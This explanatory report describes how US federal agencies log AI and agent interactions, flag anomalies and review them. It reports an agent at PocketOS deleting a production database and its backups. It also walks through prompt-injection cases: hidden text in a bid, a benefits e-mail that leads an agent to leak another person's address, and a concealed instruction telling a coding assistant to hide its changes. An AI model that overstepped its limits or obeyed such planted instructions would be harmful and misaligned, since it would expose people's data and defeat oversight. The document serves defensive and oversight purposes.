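# Logging AI interactions and flagging anomalous behaviour for human review in US federal agencies

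## How an AI interaction becomes a log entry, a flag and a review

Logging is the automatic recording of what happens in a computer system. Logs help cybersecurity teams detect suspicious activity and investigate incidents, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). AI assistants have given US federal agencies a new kind of activity to record. An AI interaction is one exchange in which an employee types a request and the system looks things up, sometimes takes action, and returns an answer. Agencies have to decide how much of each interaction to keep and which behaviour to flag, and they need people to review what is flagged.

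Several bodies shape those decisions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, sends agencies binding memoranda. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) turns the security memoranda into technical guidance, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the audit controls that federal systems follow. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates AI purchases for the whole government. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 29 September 2026), requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in new official documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term covers the same technology.

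### One request, five steps

In an invented but ordinary case, a contracting officer at a civilian department has three bids for a cleaning contract. She asks the department's AI assistant to summarise them and draft a note to her supervisor.

First, as the request passes through, the software writes an entry with the time, her user name, the tool and the files it opened. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 2026) requires logs that let an agency establish who performed an operation and what data it touched. This metadata shows that she asked something about three files, but not what she asked or what came back. For that the agency needs content logging, which records the text of the prompt, the retrieved passages and the output. Content takes up more space than metadata and is far more sensitive. In this case, it includes prices from the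 bids that competitors would like to see.

Where an agency records AI interactions affects what it catches. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security vendor Fortinet Federal, recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors inputs and outputs, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He pointed out that text from a website or a tool can become part of the model's input. A record of only what the employee typed and read would then omit text that shaped the answer.

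The entry then goes into storage, often in a central repository or analytics platform where security teams can look for patterns across systems, as FedTech's *Identity Security Is Critical to AI Adoption in Government* (2026) describes. OMB distinguishes "searchable" logs, which detection software can use immediately, from "retrievable" ones, which someone must first fetch from an archive and prepare. An archived entry may be good evidence, but it won't trigger an alert while it remains in the archive. Audit logs also need protection against alteration, since the person or program under suspicion may have had access to the system that produced them. According to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026), CISA asks agencies in its August 2026 logging guide to plan around whether they can use their logs when an attack occurs.

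Detection software checks the searchable entries as they arrive. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as flagging any number formatted like a Social Security number that is being sent to an outside tool, regardless of who sends it. Other software builds a baseline of what an officer, or similar officers, usually do and flags departures from it. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* recommends the second method, on the grounds that a valid login does not make the activity after it safe. But an anomaly is only a departure from a rule or a usual pattern, and it can be legitimate. For example, an officer who receives forty bids in the last week of the fiscal year will look unusual even though she is doing her normal work.

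When a rule matches or a score passes a threshold, the software raises a flag, an alert that somebody should examine the interaction. A colleague can also raise a flag. Flags normally go to the agency's security operations center (SOC), the team that watches the logs and responds to alerts. FedTech advises teams to rank incidents by severity, so that a leak of personal or national security information gets attention before an agent's contact with low-sensitivity data. Identity-management tools can also suspend an agent's credentials automatically, before anyone investigates.

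At the fifth step, a human analyst decides what the flag means. Suppose the rule fired because one bidder had put a Social Security number in its bid. The analyst checks that the assistant is an approved tool and that the bids belong to the officer's own procurement, then closes the flag. In a more serious case, the analyst might suspend the account or refer the matter to the privacy office. The review is quick if the log includes the content of the interaction, but if it has only metadata, the analyst has to call the officer or guess.

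### The same request with fifty tool calls

An agent takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, e-mail or databases. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, describes agents as systems that operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. Government and industry now use agents, and CISA (2026) noted their growing place in mission-critical environments when it announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber centres of four allied countries.

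An agent given the contracting officer's request and permission to complete it might search the shared drive, open the bids and their attachments, look up each bidder in a contractor registry, query a database of past performance, read the bidders' websites, write the note and email it to the supervisor. This might take fifty tool calls, but the officer sees only her request and the finished note.

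FedTech points out that every login attempt, database query or call to another program's interface may produce its own log entry. An agent that makes fifty calls can therefore leave well over fifty entries, scattered across systems with different owners. Most are routine. But suppose call 31 opens a bidder's website, call 32 opens a confidential file that the task did not require, and call 33 sends data to an outside address. The agent may have had permission for each call, and only the sequence gives the analyst a reason to worry. The analyst can see that sequence only if all fifty calls carry the same session identifier.

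*AI security event logging*, by the vendor Prediction Guard, recommends that each log entry record the agent's identity, the tool it called, its authorisation at that moment and the outcome. The vendor has an interest in more logging, but its reason is sound. An agent can escalate in steps from harmless calls to harmful ones, and an analyst cannot recognise the escalation by looking at each step separately.

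If the agent works under the officer's own credentials, all fifty entries carry her name, and nobody can later separate what she did from what the software did. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department (USDA), said at the event MeriTalk covered that he would not give an agent his own privileges or roles. His concern was access, but with a separate identity for the agent, the log would also show which actions were its own. FedScoop cites a survey by a centre of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency in which 44% of organisations had minimal or no visibility into what AI agents were doing.

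### Three purposes, with different demands

Agencies log AI interactions to detect threats in real time, to keep the interactions traceable and to review compliance. One entry can serve all three purposes, but they require different data at different speeds.

Real-time threat detection works in seconds to minutes. OMB calls it continuous event monitoring (CEM), which means watching activity as it happens, flagging anomalies promptly and responding in time. It depends on every system supplying a few consistent fields, such as identity, time, network address, tool and volume of data, in a form that software can compare immediately. The text of most prompts adds little, unless the text itself contains the attack. Speed matters more with agents, because a session of fifty calls may be over before an analyst opens the first alert.

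Traceability means being able to reconstruct a session later. OMB's term threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF) covers reconstruction after a known or suspected compromise. The SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached agencies through a software supplier, made the need for this clear because several agencies lacked the logs to investigate such cases, according to Federal News Network. With AI, the need extends to sessions without an attack. If a losing bidder complains that the summary left out its discount, the department must find out which version of the bid the system opened, which passages it retrieved and what instruction it had. Running the request again won't establish what happened, since generative models can produce different outputs from identical inputs, as GAO notes in discussing their use in security. The recorded content may therefore be the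 only evidence. Delays of hours or days do little harm to this kind of work, but a call missing from the log can ruin it.

Compliance reviewers determine whether people and systems followed the rules. They check whether the tool was on the approved list, whether the employee had authority to use the data, and whether a required sign-off took place. The review may take place weeks or months after the interaction. Some of the evidence is outside the interaction, in approvals, policies and access lists, and reviewing a sample of sessions may be enough.

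In August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration advised agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Agencies should keep AI material that they rely on in decisions, use for official business, circulate or put into an agency system. By that test, the note to the supervisor is very probably a record. A trial summary that the officer read and discarded probably is not, even though a copy may be kept in the security log for other reasons.

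An agency's logging can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly. A log with little detail may trigger an alert within ten seconds but leave investigators unable to determine what the prompt was a month later. An archive of complete transcripts that no software can search quickly would provide the records needed for the bid protest but would not help stop the data leaving at call 33.

### Whose behaviour is anomalous

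A flag may point to the user's conduct, an outside attack on the AI system or the system's own behaviour. The most familiar of these is the user's conduct, such as when an employee pastes sensitive information into an unapproved AI tool, perhaps with bad intent but perhaps more often to save time. MeriTalk reports that Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), stressed the danger of personal and law-enforcement information leaving agency networks through AI use.

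An outsider can log in with stolen credentials and appear to be an employee, or can attack without logging in by planting instructions in text that the system will later read. Fernandez described the second method, called prompt injection, as a realistic threat to agencies. In the contracting example, a bidder could hide an instruction in its proposal for any AI reader to rank that bid first. The officer would have done nothing wrong, and the log would contain no login by an outsider.

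Some failures have no culprit. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a private company that makes software for automotive businesses, met mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The chief executive attributed the deletion to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* also lists gradual degradation through model drift among the problems that monitoring has to detect, and drift may leave no single session that looks wrong.

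These causes can leave nearly the same trace. If one employee's account opens four thousand personnel files at two in the morning, she may be copying them, a thief may have her password, or her agent may have misread a request for "all current staff". A prompt injection is even harder to classify, because an outsider supplies the instruction, the agent carries it out and the employee's name may be on the entry. Managers and insider-threat staff should handle misconduct, the SOC should handle an attack, and the owner of a faulty agent should change its permissions or switch it off. To tell these cases apart, an analyst usually has to see what came before the odd event, and often the content as well.

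### Approval before the act, review after it

Prior approval means that a person must consent before the AI system's action takes effect. In after-the-fact review, a person examines a flagged or sampled interaction after it has happened. The contracting officer with a simple assistant gives prior approval automatically, because the note goes nowhere until she sends it. An agent that can send e-mail doesn't need her to do that, so the department has to add an approval step if it wants one.

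In the PocketOS case, prior approval would have meant a confirmation step before deletion. GAO lists mandatory human authorisation for consequential AI-initiated cybersecurity actions as one of sixteen alternative policy options, and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets human-oversight duties for high-impact AI uses. After-the-fact review lets the work proceed and gives the reviewer the whole session to judge, but some harm may already have been done. Fernandez's "kill switch", which lets the responsible employee stop an agent, is neither prior approval nor after-the-fact review, because it is used while the agent is working and nobody has to consent to each step.

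For after-the-fact review, the log must record the session. For prior approval, it should also record what the approver saw on the screen and when they consented, because a record of the click alone would not let the agency later prove what was approved.

### Scale, and two disputes

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates discounted technology for the government as a single customer. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, said that more than 120 orders for its AI products had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people across government, as reported in Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Will later gave the figure as over 3.4 million users, but "availability" is the safer term because not everyone with access to a tool uses it. The number may also have changed, because GSA has since put its ChatGPT offer on a consumption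 basis, under which agencies pay for what they use.

No published count shows how many interactions these people have. An illustrative assumption of ten per user per working day gives 34 million a day, or nearly 1,200 a second over eight hours. If only a tenth of the people with access were active, the total would fall to 3.4 million a day. Agents would increase the volume. If one in a hundred of the 34 million interactions became a session of fifty tool calls, those sessions would add 17 million tool calls to the daily log.

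At such volumes, agencies and their advisers disagree on whether to record every interaction or only those whose risk justifies it. They also disagree on whether a person must review what AI systems do, or whether automated monitoring and narrow permissions can replace most of that review. Phogat says a human always has to be in the loop, while Rojas takes the opposite view in the headline of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

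## The case for recording every interaction

An agency can delete records it turns out not to need, but it cannot recover an interaction it never recorded. Suppose a contracting officer asks an AI system to summarize bids. The request looks like millions of others made that day, but if a losing bidder protests six weeks later, investigators will need the record of it. A rule for keeping only some records would have to select this one before anyone knew about the protest.

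Agencies can predict to some extent which interactions will matter. An agent that can change benefit payments is more likely to end up in an investigation than a tool that checks spelling. But the case for recording every interaction still holds if some of the sessions investigators later want look harmless at the time, and attackers have good reason to make theirs look harmless.

AI agents strengthen the argument, because investigators need the whole sequence of a session. If an agency had a 99% chance of keeping each log entry, independently of the others, it would have about a 61% chance of keeping all fifty entries of a fifty-call session. If the chance for each entry fell to 90%, the chance of keeping all fifty would fall to about 0.5%. In practice, gaps are rarely independent, because a system tends to send either all its logs or none, and a sensible agency would sample whole sessions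 instead of entries. But a random 10% sample of sessions would still omit nine in ten of those an investigator might ask for.

The cause of a problem may also lie in a session long before the damage appears. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. In one demonstration in the catalogue, a researcher hid an instruction in the header of a shared Google document, in tiny type that matched the background. When a user referred to the document, ChatGPT followed the instruction and saved false facts to its memory, where they could affect every later chat. An investigator tracing a wrong answer in June might have to go back to a routine document query in March. If the agency had kept only sessions that looked suspicious, the March session would probably be gone.

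A full log also lets analysts who find the hidden sentence in one session search all the others for it and find out who else opened the document. They can find near misses too, which RAND says effective monitoring should detect. An employee who deletes a strange line from a draft may never report it. The log can also clear an employee whose account opened the wrong file, because it records what she asked for.

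### Who argues for it

Bill Wright made a broad version of the argument in October 2025, in FedScoop's *It's time to modernize logging requirements for agencies*. He was then head of government affairs at Elastic, which sells logging software. Wright wanted OMB to revise M-21-31, its 2021 memorandum on logging, so that agencies would stream all log types to a central location in real time and have "an unbroken chain of evidence" for security events. He wrote that persistent attackers will exploit the gaps if agencies collect logs intermittently or by tiers of event.

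Wright's main example was Log4j, a vulnerable piece of code embedded in many systems. He wrote that organisations with continuous monitoring resolved the problem in minutes while others spent months searching, but he gave no source for the comparison. His article is about federal logs in general, not AI interactions, and finding vulnerable code across a network is a different task from reconstructing what an AI system did. He defined continuous logging as capturing "all relevant data from all relevant sources", so someone still has to decide what is relevant.

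The software trade association BSA made a similar request in *Static Logs in a Dynamic World Leave US Agencies Vulnerable*, asking OMB for logs that are continuous, standardised, backed up and integrated across systems. Wright and BSA object mainly to gaps in time, but an agency could log continuously and still omit the text of every prompt. Both also speak for an industry that would gain from more logging. In May 2026 OMB instead replaced M-21-31 with a policy of logging by risk.

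MITRE's advice is more specific to AI. Its ATLAS entry on "AI Telemetry Logging", last modified in June 2026, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions, their data access and tool use, any installation commands, and the agent's identity. MITRE makes no exception for low-risk uses, and it suggests that logging may deter attackers who want to stay hidden. But the entry is only a few sentences long and doesn't discuss the cost of logging. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* also recommends choosing security controls that match the level of risk, so MITRE's support for recording everything is qualified.

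RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* goes less far, recommending regular monitoring and auditing of interactions with a model's interface. A related RAND control calls for continuous monitoring for unusual inputs or outputs. Software can only check the inputs it receives, so this advice implies capturing a great deal, but not keeping it all, since a monitor can examine a prompt and then discard it. RAND's appendix on recording agent activity takes its definition of monitoring from the vendor ZBrain and lists commercial products, but doesn't specify how much an organisation should record.

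Microsoft comes closest to arguing for recording every interaction. Its *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells administrators to capture all agent interactions for threat detection and forensic investigation. Microsoft has a financial interest in this advice because it sells the storage, but its warning about gaps is sound. An agency that keeps the default retention of 30 days will have lost the evidence if an attacker compromised an agent three months ago.

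### What a complete record contains

A complete record must let someone who was not there reconstruct the interaction, which requires the twelve kinds of information below. The right-hand column gives the nearest match in NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for federal systems, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. FedRAMP is the programme that assesses cloud services for federal use. Some matches are a matter of interpretation because NIST wrote the controls for computer systems in general.

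| Information | What an investigator learns from it | Nearest audit control |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who made the request | AU-3: identity |
| Agent identity | Which software acted | AU-3: identity |
| Delegated authority | On whose behalf the agent acted, and within what limits | AU-10: evidence of who, or what process acting for them, did something |
| Model and version | Whether the behaviour began with a model update | AU-3(1): additional information |
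| System instructions | What the agency or vendor told the model before the user's request | AU-3(1) |
| Prompt | What the user asked for | AU-3(1), or AU-14: session content |
| Retrieved documents | What other text reached the model | AU-3 for file names; AU-3(1) for the text |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What the agent did and what it got back | AU-3: event type, location and outcome; AU-3(1) for the details |
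| Output | What the user or recipient received | AU-3(1) or AU-14 |
| Policy decision | Whether a rule or filter allowed the action | AU-3: outcome |
| Time | The order of events | AU-3: time |
| Session identifier | Which entries belong together | AU-3(1) |

AU-3, the control on the content of audit records, requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. NIST's discussion, quoted in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, gives examples such as time stamps, network addresses, process identifiers and file names. An agency can meet these requirements without keeping any of the prompt's text.

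An agency has to use other provisions to record the prompt. AU-3(1) lets the agency specify additional information for its audit records, and FedRAMP includes it in two of the three baselines it shows, Classes C and D. AU-14 covers recording the content of a user's session. It requires the agency to define the circumstances for recording and consult legal counsel, and FedRAMP includes it in none of the three classes. An agency therefore chooses whether to add content logging, and privacy questions are a large part of that choice.

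SP 800-53 also does not require agencies to log every kind of event. Under AU-2, an agency identifies the event types a system can log, selects a subset, and must explain why that subset is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. Supporters of full recording can cite this requirement, because an agency that omits prompts would have to explain how it would investigate a planted instruction without them. In the discussion of AU-2 reproduced by STIGViewer, NIST also advises organisations to consider the steps in distributed, transaction-based processes, a description that fits an agent making fifty tool calls across several systems well.

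The other controls govern what happens to the selected events. AU-12 requires systems to generate the records, and FedRAMP applies it to all components where audit capability is available. AU-6 requires the agency to review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity, at a frequency it sets, so an agency that logs everything but never reviews the records fails AU-6. AU-9 protects the records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and AU-11 requires the agency to keep them for a period it defines.

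NIST plans to adapt these controls to AI through overlays, which are versions of the catalogue tailored to a particular kind of system. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to comply with the executive order. NIST proposes overlays for five use cases, including single agents and systems of several agents, but the page shows no published overlay for either of these two. Until NIST publishes one, each agency has to decide where a prompt or a model version belongs in its audit records.

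### A planted instruction in a benefits office

An invented example shows why the additional information is useful. A caseworker in a benefits office asks an agent to answer a claimant's e-mail about a late payment. The claimant's file is case A. Somebody has planted an instruction in the e-mail, and the agent then opens case B, another person's file.

| Time | Event | Visible in metadata alone | Visible only in the content |
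|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Request | The caseworker started a session with the agent | She asked for a reply about a late payment in case A |
| 09:02:14 | E-mail opened | The agent read a message from an outside address | Below the question, in white type, a sentence tells AI assistants to look up case B and include the home address |
| 09:02:18 | Case A opened | The agent read the file, and the permission check passed | The file gives the payment date that the reply needs |
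| 09:02:21 | Case B opened | The agent read the file, and the permission check passed | The case number in the agent's search matches the one in the e-mail, and the caseworker never mentioned it |
| 09:02:27 | Reply drafted | The agent saved a draft to the outside address | The draft answers the question and adds the home address of the person in case B |

An analyst can see from the metadata that the agent read two case files in one session and drafted a message to someone outside the agency. That might be enough to raise a flag, but it might also be routine, because caseworkers often have reason to open linked files, such as those of two members of one household. The permission checks don't help the analyst tell which it is, since the agent was allowed to read both files.

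Even a suspicious analyst needs the content as well as the metadata to tell whether the caseworker was curious about a neighbour, the agent confused two similar case numbers, or the e-mail contained an instruction to the agent. If it did contain one, the analyst can also search for its wording in every other inbox that an agent has read.

For this to work, the log has to preserve the text exactly as the model received it. In another demonstration catalogued by MITRE, researchers used invisible characters to hide an instruction in a coding assistant's configuration file. Neither code editors nor GitHub's approval screen displayed the characters, and a screenshot or tidied copy of the file would have omitted them.

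The hidden instruction also told the assistant not to mention the changes it was making, and gave it wording to use if it did mention anything. A log of the assistant's answers would therefore have shown nothing wrong. Investigators would have needed the retrieved file and the resulting code. This is a good reason to record what an agent reads and does, and to be cautious about any explanation it gives, because an attacker may have written it.

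Even a log of the full content doesn't completely explain the agent's behaviour. It shows that the planted sentence reached the model before the agent opened case B, and the matching case number makes it very likely that the sentence led the agent there. But it doesn't show how the model weighed that sentence against the caseworker's request, or why the same model might ignore a similar sentence the next day.

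### An agent on borrowed credentials

In the table, the agent has its own identity. If it had used the caseworker's login, the log would have shown her opening case B, a file she might never have heard of.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, says that handing personal or workplace credentials to agents has quickly become common, and warns that this creates gaps in accountability. The same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under her local account, because it can then impersonate her and use her broad access. NIST recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

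That binding lets the log record delegated authority. A separate name for the agent would show that software opened case B, but not for whom. A useful entry would record that a particular agent was acting for this caseworker, with permission to read the cases assigned to her. If case B was not among them, the entry would also show that the agency had given the agent more access than it needed.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project to show how organisations could do this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking users to the agents that act for them, linking each action to the agent that performed it, and tracking where prompts and input data came from. In the benefits office, tracking these sources would let the log mark the planted sentence as text from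 an outside e-mail rather than part of the caseworker's request.

The paper is a draft on which Booth and colleagues seek advice. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or exist only for one task. The choice affects the log, because the identifier of an agent that existed for ten seconds is of little use later unless the agency also recorded what it referred to. They also ask how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intent, and how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorisation.

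The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and still invites more. NIST intends the project's final product to be a practice guide, which it has not yet posted there.

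Some commercial systems already separate agents from people in their logs, but the result can be confusing. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* explains how agents appear in the logs of Entra, the company's identity service. When an employee signs in to use an agent, Entra records this in the ordinary user log. When the agent reaches a resource under its own identity, Entra records this in the log for service principals (identities for software), with the type "agent ID user". An agent that has its own mailbox appears in a third log, for non-interactive user sign-ins, with the type "agent user".

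An analyst who watches only ordinary user sign-ins would therefore see the caseworker sign in but not what the agent did afterwards. Microsoft warns that filters written for older kinds of identity can miss agent traffic entirely, even though the entries are already in the logs. Administrators have to add the new identity types to their dashboards and alert rules. An agency could have every entry and still overlook the agent, which is a difficulty for supporters of full recording.

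Sign-in logs also cover only part of the record. They show which access policies applied and whether the system granted or blocked access. To learn which case file the agent opened and why, an analyst has to connect the sign-in logs to the case system's log and to the recorded prompts and documents.

### Proving that nobody changed the log

A complete log is poor evidence if somebody could have edited it unnoticed. One safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and changing even one character of the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

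h(i) = H(h(i-1) || record(i))

Here record(i) is the current log entry, h(i-1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry, and the two bars mean that the computer joins them before applying H. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of h(i-1).

In the benefits example, the log has five entries. Suppose somebody later alters the fourth to say that the agent opened case A again. When an auditor recalculates the chain, the fingerprints for entries one to three will match the stored ones, but the fingerprint for entry four won't. Entry five won't match either, because its fingerprint depends on the fourth. Removing an entry from the middle or changing the order would also cause a mismatch.

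The chain is weaker against somebody who controls the whole log. That person could change entry four and recalculate both remaining fingerprints so that everything matches again. They could also delete the last two entries, leaving a shorter chain that is still valid. The auditor can detect either change only by comparing the chain with a recent fingerprint stored where that person cannot reach it.

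In an attack described by MITRE, malware called SesameOp received its commands through OpenAI's API, then deleted the messages and assistants it had used. An organisation that relied on the service's own history would have lost that evidence. SP 800-53 addresses this problem in two enhancements to AU-9, one for storing audit records on a physically separate system and one for protecting their integrity cryptographically. Hash chaining is one way to satisfy the second, though the control doesn't name it. FedRAMP includes both enhancements only in Class D, which has the most audit controls of the three classes.

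A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the case system had never sent its entry for case B, the log would contain four entries with four correct fingerprints, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. To find a missing entry, the agency needs to compare the agent's list of tool calls with an independent log, such as the case system's own list of who opened each file.

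Such omissions can easily happen by accident. Microsoft says its AI services have separate logging mechanisms, which administrators have to configure one by one. If an employee uses an outside AI tool that the agency never approved, the agency's AI logs won't include that use, and Microsoft suggests looking for it in network traffic instead. Traffic logs may show that the employee contacted the tool, but a reviewer would learn much less from them than from the prompt.

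Logging can also fail while an agent is working. AU-5 requires a system to alert designated staff when that happens, and an optional enhancement shuts down all or part of the system unless it has another way to log. None of FedRAMP's three classes includes that enhancement. An agency that wanted to record every interaction would need something like it, and would have to accept that a logging fault could stop the agent from answering claimants.

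## The case for recording selectively, by risk

OMB previously asked agencies for a nearly complete record of activity on their systems, which most could not produce. It now says agencies should decide what to log based on risk, because a log protects an agency only if analysts can search it in time and the agency can afford to keep it.

Recording selectively saves staff time as well as money. Staff who spend a month connecting a low-risk system to the log store can't use that time to connect the benefits database. A rule to record everything still leaves gaps wherever the money or staff run out, which may be on the most sensitive system. An agency that logs by risk also has gaps, but it chooses them and knows where they are.

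CISA takes the same position. It warns in its guidance that keeping data is not enough if analysts can't search it in the time they have for monitoring and investigation, Federal News Network reports. It also calls keeping everything in expensive long-term operational storage "often unnecessary and unsustainable".

John Harmon, a regional vice president at Elastic, defended the policy in FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era*. He wrote that stored logs don't help in a fast-moving investigation if analysts cannot query them quickly. He also thought that giving analysts access to the logs mattered more than keeping them in one central store, and cited a CISA dashboard that already works this way across almost 100 agencies. His colleague Bill Wright had argued in October 2025 for streaming all log types to a central location. Elastic sells software for searching logs and could benefit from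 either policy, so neither article is independent evidence.

### What happened to the 2021 mandate

After the SolarWinds breach, Shalanda Young (2021), then OMB's acting director, issued memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, telling agencies to log far more than before. The memorandum sorted logs by how useful they were for detecting threats and rated agencies on four tiers, from EL0 ("not effective") to EL3 ("advanced"). Agencies had one year to collect the most critical logs, 18 months to add the intermediate ones and two years to collect them all.

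Agencies also had to forward the required data to central systems in near real time. Each entry had to include a session or transaction identifier, if applicable, and the command run, where appropriate. At the top tier, agencies needed software that monitored the behaviour of every account, including accounts that don't belong to people. For designated priority logs, the baseline was 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper cold storage, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

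One of the more demanding requirements was full packet capture, in which agencies had to copy the network traffic itself and keep the copies for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to detect a breach within that time, so the copies might not justify their cost. By then, CISA was advising agencies to make "risk-informed decisions" about where to collect logs, starting with their most valuable systems. Young had also told agencies to start with those systems, but M-21-31 required them to eventually cover the rest to the same standard.

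GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) covered 23 agencies, and Federal News Network reported that 20 of them had missed the August 2023 deadline for the top logging tier. According to SecurityWeek's *GAO: Federal Agencies Yet to Fully Implement Incident Response Capabilities*, 17 agencies were still "not effective", three had reached the basic tier and three had met all the requirements. The 17 had therefore not finished collecting even the most critical logs.

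Agencies told GAO that three things held back their preparation for cyber incidents: a lack of staff, technical problems with event logging, and limits on sharing threat information. They did not list the cost of storage. In 2026 OMB wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, but it gave no figures.

GAO, however, responded to the missed deadline by warning that the government's ability to detect and investigate threats would remain constrained until agencies met all the logging requirements. The failure could equally justify hiring staff to meet the old standard or adopting a new one. It is also weak evidence about AI, since M-21-31 dealt with network traffic and ordinary computer events. Agencies that struggled to copy all their network traffic might still be able to keep the text of their prompts.

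### What OMB requires now

M-26-14 rescinded the 2021 memorandum on 22 May 2026. It tells agencies to prioritise two objectives, continuous event monitoring (CEM) and threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF). For THIRF, an agency needs fast and slow storage and must be able to combine data from several sources to map an attack.

Both objectives apply to every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that a third party operates on its behalf. An AI assistant that a vendor hosts for an agency should therefore be in scope. OMB excludes national security systems, as it did in M-21-31, and now also excludes certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Other logging rules may still apply to an agent on an excluded system.

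OMB requires every covered system to meet a common baseline, so its approach is selective mainly in the logging added beyond that. Each agency decides what further logging its threats, risks and mission justify, and writes this into an Agency Logging Plan. The baseline requires agencies to collect logs that support eleven activities. The table applies these activities to the invented benefits office, where a sentence hidden in a claimant's e-mail led an agent to open another person's file.

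| Activity that the logs must support | What they could show about the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Determining which identity performed an operation | The agent's name, if it has its own credentials |
| Determining network sources and destinations | Its connections to the case system and the mail server |
| Identifying items that someone accessed, modified or destroyed | Case A, case B and the saved draft |
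| Identifying actions that change privilege levels | Nothing, because the agent used permissions it already had |
| Identifying changes to infrastructure | Nothing, because it added and removed no equipment |
| Monitoring suspicious activity that security tools detect | An alert, if a mail filter noticed the hidden text |
| Looking for known signs of compromise | The sender's address, if analysts already had it on a list |
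| Looking for anomalous system or user activity | An unusual pair of case files in one session |
| Determining how much data an incident affected, and of what types | One extra file, with a home address in it |
| Determining how an attack got in and spread | The hidden sentence, if anyone kept the e-mail |
| Generating appropriate automated alerts for all of the above | Any alert that the agency's rules produced |

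The baseline therefore captures much of what an agent does. Logs of identities and of accessed, modified or destroyed items are the most useful, and they would cover an agent that deleted a production database, as the one at PocketOS did. The two rows marked "nothing" would matter if an agent gave itself new privileges or shut down a server.

OMB refers to AI as something attackers use and as a way to improve monitoring, but it doesn't expressly require agencies to log prompts or outputs, and none of the eleven activities mentions them. The strongest argument from the text for recording them is the requirement to determine how an attack got in. A prompt injection gets in through words, so an agency that has no record of those words may be unable to meet the requirement.

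The AI log can point to a message in the agency's mail system instead of copying its words, as long as the message still exists and nobody has changed it. A pointer works badly for a website that the agent visited, because the site's owner can edit the page an hour later.

The new baseline is also weaker than the old one for tracing what an agent did in a session. M-21-31 listed a session or transaction identifier among the minimum data for each log entry, while M-26-14 mentions "session attributes" only in connection with network addresses. An agency could log all fifty calls in an agent's session and comply with the new wording without linking the calls to one another.

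M-21-31 contained a precedent for recording content. Its log formats included database queries, which agencies captured so that investigators could replay them and see what data an intruder had taken or inserted. A prompt to an agent with access to the same database can also retrieve or insert data, but M-26-14 has no equivalent provision for prompts.

### Five levels and four dates

OMB left the technical detail to CISA, which published its Logging Reference Architecture on 20 August 2026. According to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, CISA wrote it with OMB and the council of agencies' chief information security officers, and supplied a template for the logging plans. OMB's deadlines run from the publication date, so the plans are due by 18 November 2026. Carahsoft's *New Federal Logging Mandate Explicitly Requires OT and IoT Visibility*, a vendor's page,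 lists the later dates, which match the day counts in the memorandum.

OMB rates each system from Level 0 to Level 4 on its inventory, log coverage, alerts, retention, and log protection. A system's overall level is the lowest of the five scores. The table leaves out the inventory and protection requirements.

| Level | Deadline | Inventoried assets with the required logs | Baseline requirements covered by alerts | Retention |
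|---|---|---|---|---|
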